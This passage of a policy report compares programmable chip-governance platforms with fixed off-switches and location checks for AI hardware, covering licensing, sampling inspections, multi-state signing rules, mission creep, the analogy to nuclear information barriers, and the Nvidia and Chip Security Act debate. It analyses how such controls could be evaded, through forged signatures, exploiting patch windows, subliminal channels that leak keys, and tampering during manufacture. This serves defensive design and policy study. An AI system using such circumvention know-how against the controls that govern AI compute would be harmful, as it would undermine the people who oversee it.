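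A programmable platform could receive a new signature method as an update, possibly within one three-month license period. However, the devices would check that update with the old method, so an attacker who could already forge old signatures could send their own update first. The permanent code that starts the guarantee processor also contains a fixed signature check, and replacing it would take new hardware, as with the off-switch. A platform therefore needs a strong signature method in its boot code from the beginning to benefit from its flexibility. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates and point to work by the company zeroRISC on using them when OpenTitan starts up.

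Fixed hardware can also be designed to withstand broken cryptography. Petrie proposes building several kinds of security block into each chip, some of them quantum-resistant and some that use no public-key cryptography. If a quarter of the blocks used ECDSA, an attacker who could forge ECDSA licenses would still leave the other three quarters locked. In one design that needs no cryptography, the block and the license issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly license reveals 50 of them to show that it is genuine. After five years, about half of the bits would have been revealed, but Petrie calculates that guessing a valid license would take roughly a year for each block. However, the issuer has to store secrets for every chip, and anyone who stole that database could unlock the chips.

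A circuit with only one signature method does badly on this test. One with several does much better, though it can't respond to a problem its designers didn't foresee. A platform's result depends on whether a sound update reaches the devices before a forged one.

### AI as attacker and prover

The December findings also show that AI can now help people find flaws in cryptographic methods that experts have trusted for years, and code is an easier target. A state and the platform's defenders could both use AI agents to search the platform's published source code continuously. If the defenders find a flaw first, they can repair it, whereas with a flaw in a silicon off-switch they can only warn people and redesign the next chip.

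Patching works less well here than on ordinary computers, however, because the owner who has to install the patch may be the adversary. An owner who wants to escape a rule can study the update to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw until the current license expires. With three-month licenses, that could take up to three months. Attestation helps by showing a verifier which owners are slow to update, unless the flaw also lets them fake the attestation.

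AI could also greatly reduce the work of formal proof. AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line, and proofs about software use similar tools. The checking program is small, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. If proofs took a hundredth of the work the seL4 team needed, the 126 person-years for a large rule checker would fall to little more than one, and proving each new module within a three-month cycle would look realistic. This would help platforms more than fixed-purpose mechanisms, because platforms have more code to prove and have to keep proving it.

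People would still have to write the specifications, and AI doesn't make it much easier for rival governments to agree on what counts as a dangerous training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems develop the verification software, with at least as much computing power going to other AI systems that look for mistakes. It would matter who supplies the reviewing systems, since a government might not trust a review by its rival's models.

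### Checking the chips that leave the factory

A sound design doesn't help if someone changes it during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, about one in 1,000. The tests would include triggering the tamper response and comparing images of the chip with the published design. For a million devices, this would mean giving up 1,000, worth $34 million at the H100's release price of $34,000 each.

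If *p* is the fraction of devices in the sample and an attacker has compromised *n* of them, each compromised device escapes with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels this formula as the chance that the sample contains none of them. That chance is 37%.)

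| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against someone who needs thousands of compromised chips to secretly train a large model, but it does little against someone who needs only one compromised device to steal a finished model.

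The figures assume that the tests detect every compromised device they examine. Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only some of the sample. If inspectors imaged one sampled device in ten, they would image only 1 in 10,000 devices overall. Their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 devices with a hidden circuit that shows up only in the images would then fall from 63% to about 10%.

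Distributing the chips at random makes up for some of this. Suppose an attacker buys 1% of a factory's output and wants to receive 1,000 compromised chips. If the factory assigns chips to customers at random, the attacker has to compromise about 100,000 to get that many. Even at the inspection rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of catching at least one would be over 99.99%. Random distribution would protect much less against a country that bought half of the output, since it would need to compromise only about 2,000 chips.

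The same sampling would work for location checks and off-switches, and imaging might be easier because the circuits are smaller. For both fixed-purpose and programmable mechanisms, sampling shows only that a chip matches its design, and a weakness slipped into the design would be in every chip. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened a standard for generating random numbers, and recommend that experts from rival states make each other justify every design choice. They worry more about physical defenses than about code, because nobody can mathematically prove a casing secure in the way they can prove software correct.

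### When only one side escapes

Suppose three states agree that their AI chips will block any training run above a certain size, and that all three must sign any change to the rules. One of them secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the limit from all its chips. When the other two find out, they can't repair the flaw without the first state's signature, and it refuses to sign. They also can't lift the limit on their own chips to catch up, because that requires the same signature.

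Aarne and Petrie describe this kind of one-sided failure as a serious danger of rules that the chips themselves enforce. The cheating state could also refuse to renew the current rules, which would shut down its rivals' chips. If a majority can extend the rules, the other two states can keep their chips running, but only under the old limit and with the flaw still in place. The agreement could instead let any two states change the rules without the third. That would let two honest states respond to a cheat, but also let two states act together against an honest one.

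If an agreement only verifies compliance, states that catch another cheating can abandon the limits the same day, because their own chips don't enforce them. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rivals, both sides would stay in an agreement if they thought that an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, that winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and that the first to defect had no more than a 75% chance of winning. These numbers are rough, but if the chips enforced the limits and only one side escaped them, that side's chance of winning would rise, because the other would lose time finding a way to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, which they don't find plausible at present.

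Fixed-purpose enforcement can fail in the same way. If the three states jointly issued licenses for an off-switch, a state that had bypassed its own could still withhold its signature from the other two. A training limit built into silicon would be worse in one respect, because no state could lift it for the honest two, even if all three agreed. But a software flaw in a platform could remove the restrictions on every chip in a country overnight, while bypassing thousands of small circuits on each chip would be slow physical work that the other states might notice before it was finished.

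## Can either kind be kept to its original purpose?

Mission creep can happen even when a mechanism works perfectly, because the people who repurpose it already have the authority to change it and don't need to break a casing or steal a key. A programmable platform makes this easy, since a new purpose requires a signed update instead of a new chip. Licenses can force owners to install that update, and the update can change who signs the next one.

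### From a training cap to a banned model

The seven governments in the earlier example need six signatures to replace a policy module and four to change a number within an agreed range. Suppose that each license lasts three months and also needs four signatures. The governments begin by capping training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A few years later, no chip under the agreement will run a certain language model, because four of the governments dislike its answers about a protest movement. The table shows one way this could happen.

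| Change | Reason given at the time | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Install the cap | Prevent dangerous training runs | 6 of 7 |
| Lower the cap to 10²⁵ | Developers now need less computation | 4 of 7 |
| Run large models only if they are on an approved list | Keep untested models out of use | 6 of 7 |
| Treat the list as a setting, like the cap | Add new models without long delays | 6 of 7 |
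| Strike the unwelcome model off the list | Public order | 4 of 7 |

A careful engineer would choose a list of approved models for the third change, because owners could easily evade a list of forbidden ones. The guarantee processor can recognize a model by a digital fingerprint of its weights, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint.

Censorship never received six signatures. The fourth change made it possible by reclassifying decisions about individual models as minor adjustments, which need only four governments to approve. Easier approval is fairly safe for a cap, because the four governments can only move it within an agreed range, but a list of models has no such range.

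The ban takes effect through owners' licenses. Once four governments put the new version number in the next license, a data center has at most three months to install the update. This applies even in the three countries that objected, because their three signatures are not enough to issue a license with the old version number.

Changing the signing rule would be quicker. If six governments agreed during an emergency that four signatures were enough for any update, four of them could later impose the ban directly. If a single government controlled the platform, every change in the table would need only that government's signature.

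This path is hypothetical, and a group of rival states might never get past the second row. But the intermediate rules are close to ones the platform's designers have proposed for good reasons. In his February talk, Dalrymple described a worldwide quota for advanced AI agents, in which people would trade perhaps 50,000 digital permits like taxi medallions. Some people who accept a training cap would see the quota as a sensible extension, while others would see it as control over a large part of the economy.

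A training counter built into silicon could follow this path only as far as the second row. The later steps would require new chips, which would take years.

### Why designers can't simply forbid abuses in advance

The obvious precaution is to make some future rules impossible. Dalrymple wants the signers to be able to narrow the permitted rules irreversibly, so that they can promise never to restrict certain kinds of computing. According to Petrie and colleagues, this would require a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions in that language of what is forbidden, and a bottom layer of firmware that rejects any update that violates those prohibitions.

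A "no kill switch" restriction is harder to write than it sounds. If a designer defines a kill switch as a command that turns the chip off, the restriction would miss the only reliable remote off-switch, which is a permission that lapses without any command. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block a shutdown command, since the owner controls what reaches the chip.

The designer could instead forbid any rule that stops a chip unless fresh approval arrives. This would prohibit licenses, but also the update deadline that keeps everyone on the current rules, so the platform could not force owners to install updates.

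Both definitions also miss a chip that slows down without stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, and it proposes continuous control over a chip's AI speed instead. At 1% of full speed, a job that normally takes a day would take 100 days. If the definitions allowed slowdowns of up to 50%, an authority could still double the time a disfavored company needs for every project.

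"Phoning home" is just as hard to define. Suppose a rule lets a chip run at full speed only if the owner types in a valid code, and a ministry emails the code to companies that send in their activity logs. The chip transmits nothing, and an inspector who read the rule would find an ordinary license check, because the demand for logs exists only in the ministry's procedures.

Even with a perfect definition, the designers would still have to check updates against it. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. The designers could restrict the language until every rule is easy to analyze, but they would sacrifice some of the flexibility that justified a platform. They could also require a mathematical proof that each update stays within the limits, but the proof would not reveal mistakes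 in the definition.

The bottom layer also has to be permanent, or the signers could remove the restriction along with everything else. But a permanent restriction can block a needed fix. Suppose the bottom layer rejects any rule that cuts a chip's speed by more than half. Years later, researchers find a flaw that lets thieves copy models from any chip running the old software. The safest remedy is to halt those chips until their owners update, but the bottom layer would reject it. Permanence would also prevent anyone from closing a loophole in the restriction if four governments found one.

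Petrie and colleagues add that even if all this were feasible, rule-makers might not choose to limit their own power. Rule-makers could also wait out a restriction in permanent firmware, because it applies only to the chips that contain it, and newer chips will eventually replace those.

A ratchet, which lets owners decline any stricter update, needs no formal language. Aarne and Petrie note that nobody could later add a new kind of power, such as operating licenses, to chips with a ratchet. But owners could also keep any security flaw that benefited them.

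### A permanent minimum

A device falls back on a baseline ruleset when its license or current rules expire. This ruleset guarantees that the device can still do some computing whatever the signers do, without defining every abuse. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights.

The protection this offers depends on the size of the guarantee. Suppose the baseline allows any work on an isolated group of up to 256 H100s. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model with some memory left to run it, and the group could run 16 copies. A company could also set up hundreds of such groups. A ban on the unwelcome model would then have almost no effect, but neither would a ban on a model that helps people make weapons.

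A baseline of eight chips would have 640 gigabytes of memory, which would exclude the trillion-parameter model but still protect one with 500 billion parameters. No baseline size separates harmless models from dangerous ones, and the size has to stay fixed while developers learn to make smaller models more capable. Petrie and Aarne describe the same dilemma for a baseline that permits all work at reduced speed. If the speed is too high, the authorities lose most of their ability to govern, and if it is too low, the guarantee means almost nothing.

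Aarne and Petrie would set the group size at roughly what a malicious actor could get anyway, for example from consumer chips. This is sensible because a lower limit would burden honest owners without stopping anyone dangerous.

The baseline could also name models that chips may always run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities permanently approved the most popular models, most chips that serve customers might need no license. Owners would need one only to develop new models, and the license issuers would have much less power over everyone else. In the example, the four governments could not have blocked the unwelcome model if it had been permanently approved.

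None of this is likely to be ready soon. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline ruleset technically very challenging for early versions of flexHEG. They also doubt it would satisfy a major state outvoted by the others, because that state could keep running existing models but would be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Approval by several states

If a rule needs *k* of *n* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it. With six of seven, two governments can block a change, and with four of seven it takes four. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. When six of seven must sign, a single refusal leaves exactly six.)

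Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority of states in a group could act against one member by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly in that country. They might do this over an unrelated quarrel or to make the country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

For licenses, the arithmetic has the opposite effect. The more signatures a license needs, the fewer governments it takes to stop a chip.

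| Signatures a license needs | Refusals that stop the chip |
|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 |

"Multi-party approval" can mean two different things. Petrie suggests that his embedded off-switch could require several independent bodies to agree before a chip may run. That would stop any one of them from authorizing a reckless project, but it would also let any one of them shut down an innocent project. Aarne and Petrie propose that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused to license it.

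The strongest protection against mission creep would therefore require many signatures for a new rule and few for a license. But this undermines enforcement. If a license needs only one signature, any of the seven governments can keep issuing licenses that accept the old software, and its companies never have to install the new rule. They would avoid the ban on the unwelcome model, but also a lower training cap.

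Requiring several states to approve the rules protects governments from each other, but it gives people less protection from governments. Petrie and colleagues hope that the need for consensus will limit the rules to genuine threats to international security. But rival governments can also agree on things their citizens would object to, such as suppressing leaked documents or tools for private communication.

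Aarne and Petrie suggest legal limits to address this problem. States could write the system's purpose into their laws or constitutions, and they could put enforcement features only in specialized AI chips, never in personal devices. A device that counts signatures can't check whether the signers are obeying their constitutions, so courts and voters would have to judge that. Dalrymple's proposal to make all rules public would help them, although he would allow the rules to include confidential data for testing models. In the example, everyone would see that the governments had removed a model from the list, but perhaps not which test it had supposedly failed.

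### Verification without enforcement

Petrie and colleagues argue that a platform used only for verification would give states no new coercive power, because a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse, for instance if the demand was illegal.

How much that refusal matters depends on the law. A government could make regular proofs a condition of a data center's permit, its electricity connection or its next shipment of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which governed hardware attests to its compliance at regular intervals and a licensing or oversight authority checks the result. Petrie and colleagues accept that a government might compel disclosure, but they argue that the compulsion would almost always come from the government and not from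 the device.

That distinction is real, but a platform also makes the government's job much easier. Suppose a country imposes a $10 million fine for running the unwelcome model. Without a platform, officials have to ask operators what they run and search the machines of those they don't believe. If they catch 5% of violators, the expected fine is $500,000. With a platform, they can demand signed records that account for the full capacity of every chip. If they then catch 95%, the expected fine rises to $9.5 million, making the same penalty 19 times as strong a deterrent.

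Even voluntary proofs can become hard to refuse. When honest operators can easily show that they haven't run the model, people start to suspect those who don't, which gives more operators a reason to offer proof. Economists call this unraveling. Eventually, almost the only operators who stay silent may be those who ran the model and the few who refuse on principle.

Aarne and Petrie concede that a platform could make some reporting requirements "somewhat easier". That seems to understate how much it could help a company prove what it has *not* done, which is very hard to prove by other means. But a platform can also reveal less than an inspection would, since an operator can hand over a signed yes or no instead of its full records. An owner is better off with a platform if its government would have demanded the records anyway, and worse off if its government would not have.

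So verification gives the chip itself no coercive power, as the argument claims, but it does give the state some. The chip's lack of power is still a useful safeguard, because an owner willing to face the penalty can keep using the chips, and if a court strikes down the ban, they need no new license or foreign signature to run.

The safeguard can also disappear, because enforcement is usually left out by a choice about firmware. An interlock that can block traffic keeps that ability even if it only monitors traffic for years. As long as owners can refuse updates, nobody can turn on enforcement from outside. But a government that can legally compel proofs can probably compel an update too.

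### Does a fixed function stay fixed?

People usually defend location checks by saying they can't do anything else. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* argues that a signal-delay check could not reveal what a chip is computing or slow it down, and that the chip would keep working after someone moved it. These claims are true of the check on its own.

An offline license is also a simple mechanism, but it gives its issuer far more power. The chip checks only whether a valid license has arrived, and the issuer can withhold one for any reason. Ansari describes withholding licenses from chips smuggled into a forbidden country. The issuer could also withhold them from a company that hadn't paid a fine, had published an embarrassing model or had hired people the issuer objected to.

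The issuer could ban the unwelcome model in one step, by announcing that it will renew licenses only for data centers that promise not to run it. Nobody would have to write a policy module or send out an update, and if there is only one issuer, nobody else would have to sign. A company with 10,000 H100s would have $340 million of hardware at stake, at the chip's release price.

Licenses are less precise than a platform's rules. The issuer can't see what a chip is running, so it depends on inspectors and informants, and refusing a license stops all of the owner's work instead of one model. A government might hesitate to shut down a hospital's computers because of one chatbot. But a platform's rules would generally be the same for everyone, while a license can be refused to a single owner. Petrie and colleagues call mechanisms of this kind discretionary for that reason.

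Even an off-switch in silicon may become more complex in the next generation. Petrie presents his design as a possible foundation for more sophisticated governance, including a verifiable record of what a chip has done.

#### From a location report to a geofence

Two narrow mechanisms can also combine into a broad one. If a chip needs a license, and the issuer renews it only when the chip proves it is in a permitted place, the location report becomes a geofence. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends this outcome for new chips, which would have to prove their location securely to function.

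Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework, moving a country to a stricter tier would have affected what its companies could buy next. With a geofence, the same decision could also stop the chips they had already bought from working.

Whoever runs the landmarks would also gain power. Petrie and colleagues warn that the operator can decide what counts as a permitted place. If each request identifies the chip that sent it, the operator can also disable a particular chip by not replying. Anonymous requests would prevent this, unless the operator refuses to answer them. Chips could instead accept landmarks run by any of several states, so that one state's landmarks would be enough, like a license that needs only one signature.

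#### A fixed function in firmware

If a location check is delivered as firmware, whoever holds the signing key can change what it does. The key holder is usually one manufacturer, which has to obey the law of its home country. Firmware updates are a convenient way to add a location check, and they would be just as convenient for adding other functions later. If the hardware allows it, one signature could add a license or a speed limit, whereas the platform in the example needed six signatures to install a new module.

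Legislators have already considered going further. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the bill, as introduced in 2025, would also have directed officials to assess mechanisms that verify a chip's workload or change how it functions. Under the wording in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the bill does not direct officials to require a kill switch or geofence, but it leaves their other enforcement powers unchanged.

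A mechanism can also acquire a new purpose without any new code. Nvidia presented its location software as optional, then announced within a year that some customers would have to use its fleet software for export-control audits. The shift was modest, since the software could estimate a chip's location from the beginning. But customers could not have predicted it from the published code, because Nvidia changed its terms of business.

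### Narrow function and narrow power

A mechanism's function is what it can observe and do, while its power is what the people who control it can make a chip's owner do. The table shows that even a single-purpose device can give those people a lot of power, which is easy to miss because its function sounds modest.

| Mechanism | Function | What its controller can do, through the chip, to an owner who refuses a new demand |
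|---|---|---|
| Location report alone | Narrow | Nothing |
| Operating license | Narrow | Stop the chip |
| Location report plus license | Narrow | Stop the chip, or every chip in a country |
| Platform that only verifies, with optional updates | Broad | Nothing |
| Platform with forced updates | Broad | Block chosen work or stop the chip, given enough signatures |

The last column covers only what happens through the chip. A government with good evidence can still fine or prosecute an owner, and a platform that only verifies may supply much better evidence than a location report.

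Narrow function protects only against a controller who wants to learn or block something the hardware can't detect. It offers no protection against a controller who can already stop the chip and wants something new in return for letting it run. Limits on that power have to come from how many governments must refuse before a chip stops, how long each license lasts, what the chip can do without one, and whether an owner can challenge a refusal in court before the license runs out. If licenses lasted three months and a court took six months to decide, the chip would sit idle for at least three months, even if the owner won.

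## Which kind would chip makers and inspected states accept?

An inspection device has to satisfy both the inspected party and the verifier. The inspected party fears that the device will spy on its work or sabotage its machines, while the verifier fears that the inspected party has rigged the device to give false readings. Either party could settle its own fear by building the device alone, but that would make the other party's fear worse.

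Arms-control researchers, who have worked on this problem since the Cold War, have mostly favored simple devices that do one job. The designers of programmable platforms want more capable devices, partly because these can reveal less information.

### What nuclear inspectors chose

A state that promises to dismantle a warhead may have to prove that the warhead it presents is real. Inspectors could measure its gamma rays, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a small sealed computer between the detector and the inspectors. It analyzes the measurement and shows only a green or red light.

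Specialists call the host's check that the device leaks nothing *certification*, and the inspectors' check that its lights show the true result *authentication*.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification, and they jointly designed an information barrier. Britain could not legally share its weapon designs with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The two teams kept the barrier cheap and simple so that experts from both countries could understand all of it.

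Once a barrier has been near a warhead, the host won't let it leave, because it might have stored something secret. The inspectors have to take apart identical copies instead. Suppose the host supplies ten devices and has rigged one. If the inspectors randomly pick one to use and four others to dismantle, the rigged device has a 10% chance of being used and a 40% chance of being dismantled.

The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser took simplicity further in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). They built a prototype barrier around the 6502, an eight-bit processor from 1975 used in the Apple II. Nobody designing a chip in 1975 would have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later, and either side can buy old stock from sellers the other doesn't control. Enthusiasts have mapped the 6502's circuit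 from photographs. It has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with roughly 80 billion in an H100.

#### What simplicity cost

A barrier that tests only for weapons-grade plutonium will show green for any suitable lump of it, even one that isn't in a warhead. Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses a stronger test, comparing the object with a stored measurement of a reference item, but the inspectors then have to be sure that the reference warhead was real. If the light is unexpectedly red, they can't check the data to find out why. Answering a new question generally requires a new or modified device, which both sides have to examine again.

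No treaty has yet put an information barrier into routine use. New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, let inspectors use a neutron detector to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. That is much easier than confirming that an object is a warhead, and there is no warhead design to protect.

Vintage parts would be far too slow for most chip governance. A 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second. Even if it could do one useful calculation per cycle, it would need about seven years to recheck a single kernel from a Blackwell chip. It couldn't do a location check either, because a modern signature would take it many seconds and each extra second adds 100,000 kilometers to the possible distance over fiber. The delay would be acceptable for a license checker, although the circuit that halts the chip would still have to be modern.

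#### A single-purpose device can leak

In the late 1970s, American officials considered letting the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Sensors in the silos would send signed messages, so the Soviets could tell the reports were genuine. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that someone could hide extra information inside the signatures, and that ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo in a thousand. Simmons tells the story in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998).

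ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's off-switch, has the same weakness when a chip uses it to sign messages. Each signature depends on a fresh secret number, typically 256 bits long, which is supposed to be unpredictable. A rigged chip could choose a number that encodes stolen data, and an accomplice who knew the chip's private key could recover it. The signature would look normal to everyone else. A strong encryption key is also 256 bits long, so a single "yes, compliant" message could leak the key that protects an entire model.

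This can happen only if the component that signs can also read something secret. A location check in its own isolated circuit could leak little, but the same check delivered as firmware to a core with access to the whole GPU could leak a lot. For an inspected state, what a device can read therefore matters at least as much as its purpose. A guarantee processor has to read secrets to do its job, so its designers need to close this channel, for instance with a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

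### The case for a platform

A simple sensor often leaves the complicated analysis to the verifier, who then needs the raw data. For example, a power meter on a data center is easy to understand, but its readings show when each training run starts, how long it lasts and when it crashes. A tap on the network cables is also fairly simple, but its raw output could include the model itself. A platform such as a guarantee processor can analyze the same data inside the enclosure and release a single signed answer, so it acts as an information barrier whose questions can be changed.

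The location check largely avoids this trade-off because its verifier needs only a distance. But some owners, such as a military with a data center whose existence is secret, may consider even that too much to reveal.

#### Would buyers want it?

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argue that owners have their own reasons to want such hardware. A developer could prove that its model passed a safety evaluation without handing the model to an auditor. A data center could show customers that nobody had altered their work. Encryption in the same hardware would make it harder to steal a model, and an exporter could sell models abroad that run only on protected chips. Ammann and Dalrymple say that purely cryptographic proofs could in theory do some of this without special hardware, but that they still require far too much computation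 for AI.

They compare today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers had no good way to know how far a car had been driven. The comparison fits, but it doesn't entirely help their case, because buyers needed some protection against tampering and a law as well as the odometer. Dishonest sellers learned to roll odometers back, and Congress made this a federal offense in 1972.

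Google already monitors the location of the AI chips in its data centers for security, according to Reuters. But Google is both the owner and the verifier, so neither of the two fears arises.

The IFP essay also concedes that companies are unlikely to build the technology on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. It calls for about $30 million over three years, with public backing, to reach a mature prototype that industry could take over. If cloud customers were asking for these guarantees as urgently as the essay suggests, chip makers would probably be competing to supply them. A coordination problem may partly explain why they are not, since a proof is of little use until others accept the standard behind it. Still, the demand looks more like a prediction than an established fact.

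#### What it could cost

Aarne and Petrie think buyers could accept a fairly small surcharge. They say that raising the overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost "would not be fatal to the proposal". At the H100's release price, this would raise the overhead from $1,700 to $3,400 per chip, or from $170 million to $340 million for a project with 100,000 chips.

Whether an owner would pay that voluntarily depends on what the protection is worth. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion, a $170 million surcharge is worth paying only if it cuts the risk of theft by at least 17 percentage points. If the theft would cost $10 billion, a cut of 1.7 points is enough. A company that runs other people's published models has no secret weights to protect, so it would benefit much less. A chip maker would also worry about competitors that don't have to add the hardware.

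#### Who could build it?

An open design would let each side look for backdoors, but a suspicious state may still refuse a device its rival designed. Aarne and Petrie think some states might accept only a new design the rivals create together, especially for the enclosure.

If the rival blocs can't work together, each could supply its own version of the same part. All data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. If one processor hid stolen data in a message, the other's version would differ and the message would not go out. A false certificate would fail for the same reason. Each bloc could also build its own casing, one inside the other, to protect the component that compares the outputs. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

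This arrangement addresses the fears that messages could be false or leak secrets, but either bloc could sabotage it by deliberately making its own processor disagree, which would lock every device. When a warhead inspection fails, the inspectors see a red light and repeat the measurement, and the warhead is unharmed. If an enforcing platform locked, however, it would shut down a data center.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be strong. They don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

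Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task because they are in the room during the measurement and measure a limited number of objects for a short time. A guarantee processor would run unattended for years, in perhaps millions of machines, while its software changed. A state that accepted version 1 after a long review would have to repeat at least part of that review for version 2.

### Would rivals keep the agreement?

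States also have to expect that an agreement will still suit them after they sign it. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals that can each keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. They find that both would keep it under fairly reasonable assumptions.

A simple calculation shows what that result depends on. In it, the present balance has a value of 1, victory has a value of *W*, and defeat and catastrophe each have a value of 0. If *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the defector's chance of winning if it does not, then breaking the agreement has an expected value of (1 − *c*) × *p* × *W*. The defector gains only when this exceeds 1.

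| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value of winning | Defection pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 74% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 2 | 56% |

The second row is close to the 75% that Aarne and Petrie give for the same values. The result depends heavily on a government's ambition. In the last row, a government that values dominance at twice the present balance would defect with only slightly better than even odds of achieving it.

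The threshold also depends heavily on the value of defeat. If losing the race were worth half as much as the present balance instead of nothing, the threshold in the second row would fall from 74% to 61%. A government that expects tolerable treatment from a victorious rival has less reason to avoid the race. Each government also acts on its own estimate of its chance of winning, and the two estimates don't have to add up to 100%. Two overconfident rivals could each believe they had an 80% chance, and then neither would want to sign.

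The same arithmetic shows why Aarne and Petrie expect verification to hold better than enforced rules, which could fail for only one side. If, for illustration, a cheat in the second row is caught early under verification and has a 65% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.88, less than the 1 it would get by complying. If enforced rules mean the rival first has to free its own chips, the cheat's chance might rise to 90%, and cheating would be worth 1.22.

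This argument assumes that verification catches cheating quickly. If detection took a year, the cheating state would have a long lead under either system. Aarne and Petrie list other limitations, including simplistic values and all-or-nothing treatment of actions and outcomes. A real state could cheat a little, or answer a small violation with a small one of its own.

A verification-only platform, the more stable arrangement in the model, is also the less threatening one. It can't stop anyone's chips, so a state that is nervous about foreign control gives up less by accepting it.

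### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

China's regulators have already responded to a much narrower proposal, American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the lawmakers' calls and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The US government had agreed to allow H20 sales again about two weeks before the summons.

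The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there was one. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, and its main requirement was to verify location, but the regulator presented tracking and shutdown as parts of the same danger. Its motives may have been mixed, because China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. The following month, news outlets reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20.

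Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on August 5 in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers would find and exploit any built-in off-switch, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read people's communications. Researchers found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

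Reber also rejected the comparison that some supporters of chip controls draw between GPUs and phones, which people can locate or erase remotely if they lose them. Reber argued that the phone features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a switch in the hardware would be permanent and outside the user's control. For the same reason, Reber did not object to open monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

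The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the Chip Security Act on broader grounds, arguing that "complex, costly, and unproven" features could damage global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same story reports a letter from companies that backed the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also asks whether such measures would preserve or erode foreign trust.

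Trade associations wanted developers to validate location checks at "global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate the checks at that scale without deploying them. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view supports the same conclusion. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. The claim rests on Foster alone,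 though Nvidia's own location software makes it quite believable.

By the end of the month, Nvidia had announced a wider compliance program that included its decision to require location checks from foreign neoclouds, along with its support for legislation to back the new remote-access rules. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive was due before Congress the next day to answer questions about advanced chips reaching China, so the shift may reflect political pressure more than the technology.

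### What the Chip Security Act would require

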